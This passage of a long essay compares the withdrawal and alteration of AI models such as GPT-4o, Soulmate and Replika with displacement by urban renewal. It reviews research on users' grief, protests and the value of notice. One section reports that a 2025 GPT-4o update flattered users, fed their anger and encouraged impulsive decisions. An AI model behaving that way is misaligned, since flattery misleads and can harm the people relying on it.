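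Later studies had trouble tracking displaced residents. In one Atlanta redevelopment, only 44% of the original residents received relocation assistance. At Chicago's Henry Horner Homes, the housing authority let half the project empty before it sought permission to demolish, and neither the authority nor researchers tracked the 800 families involved. Goetz points out that this could bias the results in either direction, because those who left early may have had more money and done well, or had more problems and done badly.

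Evidence about retired models has a more predictable bias. The posts about GPT-4o that Lai analysed were all protests, so they leave out users who were pleased with the replacement or didn't notice it. A study of displaced residents would have the same problem if it recruited its participants at a demonstration. Satisfaction figures from a lab's current customers would have the opposite bias, because they would leave out anyone who cancelled over the change.

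Goetz also points out that tracking studies compare life in the new neighbourhood with life in the old project as it was, never with life in the same project after repairs, which is what residents who opposed demolition often wanted. Better sampling wouldn't solve this problem. A lab that compares a new model only with the one it is retiring similarly leaves out the option of fixing the old model's faults and keeping it. Such repairs can also upset people, as shown by research on solastalgia, the distress of seeing one's home change for the worse while still living there.

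### Who suffered and who gained

Attachment before the move is the best-supported predictor of grief, because Fried measured it in advance. Attachment also varies widely among residents of the same place. Harbor View was a 200-home public housing project in Duluth, Minnesota, demolished under HOPE VI from 2003. Half the residents said they had no close friends there. When asked what they missed, 19% said "nothing", while others missed a porch, a basement, the community centre or the view of Lake Superior.

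Wanting to move matters too. In-Mind's *Always on the Move* cites a 1983 proposal by Stokols, Shumaker and Martinez that the psychological effect of a move depends partly on the reason for it. But people who are reluctant to move don't always regret it. Fewer than a quarter of Harbor View's residents had wanted to leave, and over half had wanted to stay. Two years after the move, 37% judged it good for them and 17% bad, while most of the others saw both good and bad in it. Some people had evidently overestimated how much they would mind, or had underestimated the new place. Replika users could be wrong in the same way when they predict how they would mourn their companion.

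Kayongo-Male describes a group displaced by urban renewal who had rarely moved before and mostly had never planned to. They received generous compensation, most felt they had enough time to look for a new home, and most were quite pleased with what they found. For them, a good new home and the money and time to find it seem to have made up for having no say in whether to move. The study can't separate the effects of the money, the time and the choice of home, because these people had all three.

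Most public housing tenants had less choice about where to move. They could use vouchers only where landlords accepted them, and families often needed to stay near bus routes, relatives or childcare. In national studies, the median distance moved was 2.9 miles. Few tenants returned to the rebuilt sites (estimates range from 14% to 25%), although many had helped plan them and had expected to return.

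Alice and Ross Llewellyn, a couple in their sixties who had lived at Harbor View for almost thirty years, had been promised first pick of the new homes there, but Ross's oxygen equipment wouldn't fit in the one they saw. They had one month to find somewhere else. A friend of their late son joined the household to help shovel snow and fetch groceries, and together they found the lower floor of an old house, which Alice loved. Within a week, she had gone from near panic to contentment.

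Cynthia Barker, who had worked at Harbor View's community centre, benefited less from better housing. She called her new flat "very nice" and liked the area, so researchers surveying only housing quality would have counted her move as a success. But the centre cut its staff as families moved out, and two years later she still had no work. Her old friends now lived across the city. "I feel like I went from 'something' to 'nothing'," she said.

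Keeping social ties usually helped. In Lansing, people who saw less of their best friends after the move remembered more grief about it. But losing ties was a relief for some women in a Boston public housing project whose friends or relatives had demanded more than they gave back. A few users may feel similar relief at losing a chatbot that pressed them to stay whenever they tried to log off.

How officials treated people also seems to have mattered, separately from what those people received. Hawkins found that residents' satisfaction with how the relocation office had treated them was related to how they felt about the move four years later. Those interviewed at length linked lasting anger to the lack of help and to having no chance to give their opinion, let alone vote on the plan, as tenants of some London estates now can. People who are still unhappy may remember officials more harshly,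 which could explain part of this link. The Quinns, a Harbor View family, are stronger evidence because they loved their new five-bedroom house and thought the move had been good for their children. Rochelle Quinn still resented the way the authority had made them move and presented it as a favour, saying "It was like we were lab rats."

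## What users lost when GPT-4o and Soulmate were withdrawn

Fried's team could interview West Enders before they lost their homes because the clearance took years to begin. AI models are withdrawn much faster, and no published study appears to have interviewed GPT-4o's users before OpenAI first removed it. Most of the evidence on what users lost comes from what they wrote after learning of the withdrawal. The best-documented cases are GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT and the closure of Soulmate.

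### GPT-4o's two removals from ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for the next 451 days. That was the longest run of any default since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Someone who started using ChatGPT in that period may never have talked to a different model.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. During the launch broadcast, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI later explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. According to Nairametrics (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured users of ample notice before any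 future retirement.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving users 15 days' notice on 29 January. Business and education customers kept it in their custom GPTs until 3 April. OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on its most-used models, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The announcement did not give safety as a reason, although OpenAI was by then facing lawsuits that linked GPT-4o to suicides.

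Fortune (2026) put the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day at about 100,000 people, fewer than the weekly figures suggest, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The percentage understates how many people liked the model. OpenAI had helped make it small by not letting free users select GPT-4o after August 2025 and by requiring subscribers to choose it over a newer default. Anyone who talked to GPT-4o once a week would also be missing from most days' counts.

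### What developers could still use

Developers kept API access to most versions of GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, as OpenAI told users on its help page at the time. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares several GPT generations, wrongly dates the end of API access to February 2026, as does VentureBeat. The only version to leave the API that month was `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the one tuned for chat, on the 17th. OpenAI later scheduled the original May 2024 version to shut down on 23 October 2026, while the August and November 2024 versions were to run until the following January.

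These surviving versions were little help to people who missed GPT-4o as it was in 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements it had made in ChatGPT to a dated version for developers, which would stay fixed. Wu found that OpenAI had not done so as of August 2026, and that the newest fixed version was still the one from November 2024. The model people knew from ChatGPT and its only counterpart in the API therefore disappeared within four days of each other.

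### Why people wanted the model kept

Wu collected 61,846 public X posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between 1 August 2025 and 31 March 2026. Replies, reposts and quote posts were left out. Wu defined each category and used GPT-4o mini to apply the definitions. The model classified 57,419 posts and excluded the rest as unclear.

Wu recorded reasons and demands separately. Many posts were slogans or expressions of feeling, and only 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The table shows how often each reason appeared in those posts. The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could give two reasons.

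| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared working history | 11.4% |

Relational continuity, which includes emotional support and a sense of safety, was the most common reason, but it appeared in only about one in seven of the posts that Wu could classify. Press coverage that presents the protest as lovers mourning a chatbot leaves out most of what people wrote. Practical and emotional reasons tended to appear together. Of the posts that mentioned a shared working history, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship, and the true overlap may be larger because Wu counted at most two reasons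 per post. The invented users Dana and Owen, one attached for practical reasons and the other for emotional ones, would both be unusual in this group. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports a similar mixture in a smaller set of protest posts.

About 27,560 posts contained at least one demand. In 46.3% of these, users wanted OpenAI to be accountable, for instance by explaining major changes and responding to their concerns, and in 42.1% they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. Another 11.6% called for a fair transition, with reasonable notice, help with moving or an adequate replacement. Only 1.1%, or 311 posts, called for compensation or other redress. Users might still have accepted a refund. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for most of the period, and people campaigning to keep something have little reason to discuss what they would accept for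 losing it.

All these percentages depend on how well GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, which Wu has only begun to check. Five AI models and one human researcher each classified the reasons in the same 200 posts. Wu measures their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the human researcher and the majority of the models was 0.80 for the lack of an alternative, 0.62 for relational continuity and 0.52 for shared working history. Those values are moderate to good, but Wu gives no separate figure for GPT-4o mini and hasn't yet tested the classification of demands in the same way. A recount would probably still show the large gap between relational continuity and working history, but it might change the order of the four reasons between 25% and 31%.

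### The first two days in Japanese and English

Users' reactions also differed by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, analysed 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, just after the first removal. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito counted a post as showing attachment if it described GPT-4o as something like a person, such as a trusted partner, or expressed pain at losing its personality. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 58 (78%) showed attachment, compared with 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). The English posts contained more insults, criticism of the company, and jokes or memes that fitted no category.

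Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese speakers tend to define themselves through their relationships and so experience the change as a broken bond, while English speakers see themselves as more independent and respond with protest or irony. But the study did not measure how users saw themselves, and the same difference could arise if Japanese and English speakers use X for different purposes.

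The method probably exaggerated the gap as well. Naito and an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, classified the posts independently, and Naito settled their 27 disagreements. When a post was ambiguous, the rule was to choose the more emotional category. Posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese, so the rule would have raised the Japanese figure more than the English one. Naito also reports a kappa of 0.82, but the real value must be lower, because 27 disagreements in 150 posts means 82% agreement before any allowance for chance.

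These problems are unlikely to explain the entire difference of 40 percentage points. At the least, the difference means that posts in one language are not a reliable basis for estimating how users in general feel. The study covers only two days because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without documenting the changes, and Naito could not have known which version later posts were about.

### The closure of Soulmate

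Soulmate's users lost a whole service, including the companions they had designed. They learned in September 2023 that they had about a week left, according to Al-Sibai, in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the closure online. She obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours and posted a request for participants on their forum, as she recalls in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*

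Banks surveyed 58 adults online around the time of the shutdown and grouped their answers to open-ended questions by theme. The title of her 2024 article, *Deletion, departure, death*, names three ways of understanding the loss. Some people saw it as a technical event, the deletion of a program, while others felt that someone had gone away or died. Some meant the death metaphorically and others literally. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) note in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of 14 studies, that the answers also included talk of murder.

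One person could hold several of these views at once. Mike (not his real name) told Banks that his heart was broken and he felt he was losing the love of his life. He also said of his companion, Anne, "I hope she can come back", as people do when someone has left. How users understood the loss also suggested what to do about it. Many tried to rebuild their companion on another platform, as if restoring a deleted file. Others held digital funerals, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues also mention.

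Banks found that the Soulmate users she talked to grieved even though they knew their companion wasn't a real person. She summarised their view as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". This matters for disenfranchised grief because outsiders often assume that someone who mourns a chatbot must have been fooled by it.

A few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University. The study's 58 participants were volunteers from one forum, so it doesn't show how common either reaction was among Soulmate's thousands of users. Many of those who wrote to Banks said they had taken up the app after a loss or because they were isolated, and some identified as autistic. They may have had fewer people to turn to than the average ChatGPT subscriber has. The survey's strength is that participants described their feelings as the closure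 happened, whereas Hawkins's interviewees in Lansing had to reconstruct theirs years later.

### Practical, emotional, social and identity losses

The practical losses are the easiest to match with those of displaced residents. Users lost a model whose behaviour they had learned to work with, and a replacement that was better by most measures could still fail at the one thing they needed. The Llewellyns had the same trouble in Duluth when the authority showed them a new home that Ross's oxygen equipment wouldn't fit into. GPT-4.1 will leave the API on the same day as the last text versions of GPT-4o, and in November 2026 developers on OpenAI's forum were discussing a request that the company keep it until there is "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement". In both cases the organisation arranging the move often doesn't know what the replacement must do, although the person affected does.

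Of the emotional losses, grief gets the most attention. One GPT-4o user wrote on X that any model could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Fried heard comparable sorrow from women in the West End. He could quantify it because he asked every woman in his sample the same questions, but no such figure exists for GPT-4o.

Anger at the company was at least as prominent. The most common theme in the posts Wu studied, at 15.3%, was how OpenAI had responded to users and whether they could trust it, slightly ahead of their experiences with the model itself. OpenAI had given users some reason to be angry. Besides the eulogy, a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and wrote "I hope it dies soon" in a public post, since deleted, in November 2025. Displaced residents such as Rochelle Quinn also remembered how officials had treated them, even when they liked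 their new homes.

Losing a model differs from losing a neighbourhood most in its social effects, because a model's users had no neighbours to lose. Some lost a companion that had taken the place of a friend, but the loss then brought many users together. Soulmate's users supported one another in forums, and about 11% of the posts that Wu could classify were about organising the campaign for GPT-4o, for example by sharing petitions. Residents of a condemned neighbourhood may organise too, but the clearance then scatters them, while an online group can continue after a model is gone.

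Outside those groups, users found less sympathy. Of the #keep4o posts that made a demand, 12.9% objected to stigma, such as descriptions of users as addicted or delusional. The city had classed the West Enders' home as a slum, and in both cases the label made it easier for others to think that nothing of value was being lost. Banks worries that people may grieve deeply without the support they would receive after losing a person.

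Loss of identity has the least evidence. For displaced residents, it meant losing a role or a link to their own past, as it did for Cynthia Barker when her work at the community centre ended. A user who has worked out difficult questions about their life with one model might feel something similar, and one of the studies reviewed by Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describes AI companions as a private space for exploring who one is. But research on identity in this field usually concerns the AI's identity and whether it has survived a change. Users disagree about that even when the change is the same. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, some members thought their companion couldn't be moved to GPT-5, while another wrote that "we never lost each other in the shift". It is unclear from the posts whether the second user had lost nothing or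 had adapted quickly.

### Quiet users and later months

The posts Wu analysed, like Lai's, came from people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, so the 36.7% for trust and relationships doesn't measure how many of the model's users felt that way. Even if all 6,270 accounts belonged to daily users, they would make up only about 6% of Fortune's figure of 100,000. The accounts also averaged about ten posts each, and counting posts gives the most weight to the most active campaigners.

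Alcívar Ponce and colleagues' review includes a survey that better reflects ordinary users. It covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, about three-quarters of whom had used a chatbot. Around 35% reported missing the chatbot after several days, and the figure for social chatbots was 50%. Mild longing therefore seems common, but it is much less severe than mourning.

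The posts are weaker still as evidence of lasting harm. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked beyond protest posts to everything people wrote in forums about AI companions. They listed 30 occasions when a company changed or closed such a service, including GPT-4o's removal and Soulmate's closure, and analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written around the time of 19 of them. Software trained on forums about depression, anxiety, stress and suicide estimated the share of each day's posts that showed signs of distress. The researchers compared the 90 days before each change with the two weeks after it, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for unrelated swings in mood.

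Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking rose immediately after the changes, and the language of grief became more intense. Suicidal language, loneliness, stress and depression increased more when a change took away something that users relied on for the relationship. These results suggest that the distress was not limited to a few campaigners, but they describe forums rather than individuals. If unhappy users post more after a change while contented ones stay away, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody feels worse than before. The list of events was also skewed towards upsetting ones, because a change that left the companion accessible was included only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction.

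Two weeks is too short to show whether grief will fade. The posts Naito collected cover two days, and Wu's end less than seven weeks after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Posting had declined by then, which could mean that people had recovered, moved to another service or given up. The studies that Alcívar Ponce and colleagues reviewed mostly judged distress from what users chose to write, without the standard questionnaires clinicians use to measure its severity. Some of those users reported regaining self-control or putting more time into human relationships after a disruption, so a longer follow-up might find benefits as well as harm.

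Researchers at Harvard have compared users' posts before and after a change to Replika, but a study like Fried's would need to interview a broad sample of users before a retirement, including people who never post and people who don't care which model they get. It would then need to interview the same people much later. Fried waited two years, which for GPT-4o would mean February 2028, but it is too late to interview users before that retirement.

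## When the personality changes but the name stays

Soulmate's users knew roughly when they would lose their companions. When a lab changes a model but keeps its name, users have no such date, and at first they may not be sure that anything has changed. Place attachment research covers this kind of loss too, because many people go on living in a home that mining or drought has spoiled.

### Homesick at home

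The environmental philosopher Glenn Albrecht coined the word solastalgia in 2003 by combining words for solace and pain. He had met Australians who lived among open-cut coal mines and mourned the landscape the mines had replaced. *Anticipatory solastalgia in the Antipodes* describes them as homesick without having left home. Nostalgia, by contrast, means missing a home one used to live in.

Albrecht and colleagues later built a questionnaire to measure this distress. Respondents rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, so totals run from 9 to 45. One statement is about missing the peace and quiet a place once offered. In the original study, residents averaged 20.8 in an area little affected by mining and 28.3 in a heavily affected one. *Environmental Distress Among Dutch Young Adults* reports an average of 24.6, with higher scores among people active in environmental organisations.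 The questionnaire therefore seems to measure general worry about nature as well as distress over one's own surroundings.

*Is solastalgia associated with mental health problems?* (2025), a review in BMJ Mental Health, found that people with more solastalgia also had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. It drew on 19 studies with more than 5,000 participants, though only five measured solastalgia numerically, according to BMJ Group's *‘Solastalgia’ might help explain effects of climate change on mental health*. The link was stronger for continuing environmental destruction than for natural disasters. The reviewers suggest that damage may hurt more when it continues or when other people are clearly to blame, and that feeling powerless to stop it could lead to depression.

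All 19 studies were observational, so the link could also arise because depressed people take a bleaker view of where they live. There is some evidence that solastalgia matters apart from practical losses. After bushfires, it predicted poorer well-being even when researchers accounted for property damage.

Two German surveys compared people who stayed beside a coal mine with people who had moved away. In one, *A Changing Home*, Krüger, Kraus and Kaifie (2022) surveyed 620 people, nearly all of them from around the Garzweiler mine west of Cologne. They used six of the questionnaire's statements, so the maximum score was 30. People who still lived by the mine averaged about 25.5, and those who had resettled in newly built villages averaged 21.2. Around a third of those who had stayed had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with a fifth of those who had resettled and 6–8% of Germans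 in general.

These figures suggest that staying in a damaged place is worse than losing it, but the two groups may have differed from the start, since the people most attached to a village are likely to be the last to leave. Holtermann, Krüger and colleagues (2025), in *Community perceptions and mental burden among (former) residents*, then surveyed 335 people at the neighbouring Hambach mine, where resettlement was almost complete. People who had stayed and people who had moved did not differ significantly in solastalgia or depression. Only physical symptoms were significantly worse among those still living near the pit. Much of the difference at Garzweiler may have arisen because the mine was still expanding at the time of the survey.

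In villages at the edge of the Garzweiler mine that were not threatened with demolition, 72% of respondents said the mine had made their living situation worse, but only 28% would have left if they could. Similarly, a lab could change a model and keep most of its subscribers even though the change made many of them unhappy.

### Replika in February 2023

Until early 2023, paying users of the companion app Replika could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their chatbots. On 3 February, after reports that minors could reach sexual content, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop handling Italian users' data immediately or face a fine. Replika's owner, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for everyone, including adults outside Italy, without telling users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes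 what followed.

Companions that had welcomed a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and many described it as rejection by a partner. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some people who had never paid for erotic roleplay also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

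On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. De Freitas and colleagues later tested this remedy in an experiment. The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app is still banned in Italy, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

The strength of the reaction is easier to understand given how close some users felt to their companions. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 Replika users on Reddit and asked each of them about eight relationships, including those with a close friend, a relative, a colleague, a frequently used app and their Replika. Participants showed how close they felt by choosing from seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. They rated their Replika higher on closeness, support and satisfaction than every other relationship except the one with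 a close family member. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they were not typical people.

In a survey, a second group of 120 users expected to mourn an AI companion more than anything else listed except a pet. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for the companion, 75 for the pet and 47 for a favourite brand. How often people used something explained about 17% of the variation in their answers, compared with about 6% for the type of thing it was. This fits the idea that frequent contact speeds up attachment, although people also spend more time with what they already love.

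To study what happened after the update, the researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify them by mood. The forums had about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before 3 February, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. Some of the posts classified as positive were jokes mocking the altered companions, or advice on getting around the new filter. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321.

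Two comparisons support the view that the update caused this. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023 but fell by one point in the same period of 2022, which rules out an ordinary seasonal change. The share also fell by four points after an update called Ask Replika in June 2023, so users were not just reacting to any update. But Ask Replika took nothing away from users, so this comparison can't show whether they minded the change in personality or the loss of something they had paid for. The requests for refunds suggest that many minded both.

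The software's labels were also rough. The researchers read 100 of the posts it had classed as sad and found that 65 were explicitly sad. In 40, users linked the sadness to losing their Replika altogether. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 but were still less than 1% of the total.

### The same companion or a different one

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the AI they talk to is no longer the same one. The idea comes from research showing that people are more likely to feel that someone has become a different person after a change in morals or personality than after a loss of memories. Studies of how people see relatives with neurodegenerative diseases show a similar pattern. If users judge models this way, carrying over users' saved memories would not reassure them much. Owen was in this position,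 with a new model that had all his notes but a different manner.

So an improvement could upset people too. To test this, the researchers asked 302 users of AI companion apps to imagine one of three updates and answer questions on 100-point scales. The table shows the average answers.

| Imagined update | Companion no longer seems the same | Mourning for the original |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks and acts exactly as before | 18 | 14 |
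| Understands language better and stays on topic | 46 | 21 |
| Talks with over 8,000 other users and is in love with over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

Participants agreed that both changed companions were more capable than the original. Better language skills made the companion seem much less like itself, but people expected to mourn only slightly more. They expected to mourn much more when the update also made the relationship less exclusive. Users can evidently notice that a model has changed without grieving over it, and their grief seems to depend on how the change affects the relationship.

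The film *Her* inspired the update with 600 lovers, and no lab is likely to advertise one like it. Participants also only imagined their reactions. In a further experiment, users thought a companion had changed more if it turned cold or refused erotic roleplay than if it lost its facial expressions. That result is more useful to a lab because it suggests which changes need the most care.

### From a companion app to ChatGPT

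People choose Replika for company, but most use ChatGPT for other reasons. In 2026 De Freitas and his colleagues published a study of 54,861 Reddit posts about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after Replika's update and the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles reports in the Harvard Gazette that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Users of both products said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

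Among the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These mentions are not diagnoses, since a person can write "depressed" after a bad day and a person who is seriously ill may not post at all. The percentages cover only these posts, so they don't show how many users overall were in difficulty. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users select themselves and are more likely than others to use these products heavily.

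Even so, the results show that the reaction extended beyond apps sold for romance. A rise of 13 percentage points in the ChatGPT forums is substantial because those forums had a much wider mix of readers, many of whom probably had no bond with GPT-4o.

### GPT-4o before its retirement

GPT-4o had changed several times while its name stayed in ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. After the best-known update, on 25 April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw that update three days later.

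OpenAI explained that it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company released it. It had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

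This case complicates the comparison with a spoiled landscape. Users had a model they knew, it changed without notice in a way many of them disliked, and the old version returned within days. But the trial also showed that people may like a personality that is bad for them. A lab that decided whether to change a model's personality purely by what users enjoyed would sometimes have to keep the flattery.

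In September 2025, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their emotional messages, although GPT-4o itself had not changed. OpenAI had already said early that month that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. After subscribers noticed the switching, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models message by message when a conversation became sensitive or emotional.

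So a user could get one reply from GPT-4o and the next from a different model in the same conversation. For somebody attached to GPT-4o, this would be like talking to a friend who turns formal whenever the subject becomes personal. Companion users in the experiment found a similar coldness disruptive. But OpenAI had a serious reason for the switch, because some of those messages came from people in danger, and a familiar model is not necessarily good at recognising that.

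### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many people who protested over GPT-4o said its successors were cold and had lost its empathy. In March 2026, Michael and Anastasia Keeman of Keido Labs, a small research company in Liverpool, tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm. The Keemans ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. Another AI model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, three of which appear in the table.

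| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting when someone was in danger, but they also gave more advice best left to professionals.

The models differed much more in some conversations than they did on average. In one, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better in the conversation about panic attacks, scoring 9.7 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 7.6 for GPT-5-mini.

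The Keemans suggest that people remember GPT-4o as warmer because it was less predictable. In their account, it had more very good moments, which users remembered, and more failures, which a person in crisis was unable to notice. This is speculative. Empathy scores varied only slightly more for GPT-4o than for GPT-5-mini, and they varied most for o4-mini, which never had a similar following. The Keemans reply that far fewer people talked to o4-mini for company.

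Users who miss GPT-4o have good reasons to doubt that the test is conclusive. It used the API, so it didn't recreate GPT-4o as people knew it in ChatGPT, and OpenAI didn't recommend GPT-5-mini as a replacement. The system prompt told all three models to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in how warm they are by default. Average scores were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to outscore another. The scores came from a product that Keido Labs sells, and no human experts checked them.

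The test provides better evidence on safety than on empathy, because the safety differences were larger and followed a clear order across the three models. It also shows how users could correctly notice a change but misidentify it. The empathy score measured whether a reply recognised and reflected a person's feelings. Users who called a model cold may have meant its rhythm, its jokes, or how readily it moved from sympathy to instructions, all of which can change without lowering that score.

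Distress over a changed model differs from solastalgia because the change may help users. An opencast mine does nothing for the health of the people beside it, but a change that makes a model feel less familiar may also make it more likely to detect that a teenager is in danger. A user can be sincerely distressed by a change that a lab was right to make. That distress is a reason to explain the change and introduce it carefully, but only sometimes a reason to reverse it.

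### Silent change and open retirement

For people who depend on a model for their work, a silent change is clearly worse than an announced one. Suppose Dana, the invented editor of technical manuals, finds one morning that her instructions to the model no longer work. If the lab has announced an update, she knows where to look. Otherwise, she may spend days rewriting instructions that had nothing wrong with them, and she can't tell her client when the problem will be over.

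For people like Owen, the case is plausible but less certain. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that distress depended less on the technical change than on how users understood it. Many users saw the companion as separate from the company that ran it, so they could believe that it still existed and that the company had trapped or censored it. When a lab changes a model without explanation, users have to come up with their own, and believing the companion is trapped gives them a reason to keep trying to rescue it. When a lab retires the model, users at least know that the name no longer refers to the model they knew.

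The German surveys suggest that knowing what is planned doesn't necessarily make people feel better. At Garzweiler, about 45% of respondents whose villages were due for demolition had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety, compared with 31% in the unthreatened villages at the edge of the pit and 19% of people who had already resettled. Residents of the threatened villages had known about the plan for years, but political changes had made it uncertain whether the demolition would go ahead. An announcement that leaves the outcome open can evidently be very hard to live with.

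Replika's users got no warning, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 before its release, and negative posts rose about twice as much in the Replika forums. That difference shouldn't be credited to the advertising, because Replika's change felt like sexual rejection in an app that people used for intimacy, which could explain all of it. Users can also know that a new model is coming without knowing that they are about to lose the old one.

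Openness did not prevent anger over GPT-4o either. Everyone could see that OpenAI had removed the model in August 2025, but users still protested. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, Lai concluded that the forced switch was the main cause of the protest, more than emotional attachment alone. Do and colleagues also found that the kind of loss made a difference. People may care more about what they lose, and whether they have any choice about it, than about whether the lab tells them.

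A silent change is probably worse for users than an announced change of the same size. Whether it is worse than retirement depends on how much changes. When a model is retired, users lose everything familiar about it at once, while an update may alter only its tone. The lab can also reverse an update quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

None of these studies compares people who were told about a change with people who weren't. A lab could do this fairly easily, since labs often release an update to some users first and could explain it to half of them. Researchers could also have used OpenAI's October 2026 changes to GPT-6 as a rough test of the effect of the change itself, because those changes affected free users but not most conversations on the expensive plans. The researchers would have had to account for differences between paying and non-paying users.

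The research so far starts from changes that caused an outcry. Labs adjust their models far more often than that, and an update that nobody notices produces no angry posts for researchers to count. The average unannounced change may therefore do very little harm, even though a few have done a great deal. Some users probably also blame an update for a run of bad replies when the lab has changed nothing. Without a public record of what the lab changed and when, neither users nor researchers can distinguish these cases from real changes.

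## How much notice helps, and what it is for

Replika's users had no warning when their companions changed in February 2023. A lab that announces a retirement date gives people time to finish work, save conversations, look for a substitute, say goodbye and perhaps object. Some of these tasks take an evening and others take weeks, and some can be done after the model is shut down.

### What users need the time for

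Finishing work takes longest for people who have built the most around a model. Dana, the invented editor of technical manuals, spent three weeks getting her instructions to work on the replacement. With the 15 days' notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o in January 2026, she would have been about a week short. For part of that time she also needs both models, so she can give them the same chapter and compare the results. After the retirement she can test only the new one.

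Saving conversations takes users minutes if the app has an export button and days if it doesn't. They can do this after the retirement if the company keeps old conversations readable. They can also keep looking for a substitute after the model is gone, but they then have to compare each candidate with their memory of the old model.

Users can say goodbye quickly, but they need to know beforehand when the model will go. Soulmate's users had about a week's notice, which was enough for some of them. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), a Chinese article on the collapse of AI companion companies, recounts what users told Jaime Banks they had done. Some explained to their companion what was about to happen, and others pulled away from it early. A few wrote a last scene in which they and their companion sat on a sofa holding hands until the servers shut down.

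Objecting helps only if the lab is still willing to change its mind. In August 2025, users got GPT-4o back within days, even though they'd had no notice of its removal. In 2026 they had 15 days' notice, but the lab still retired the model.

### The rules for homes

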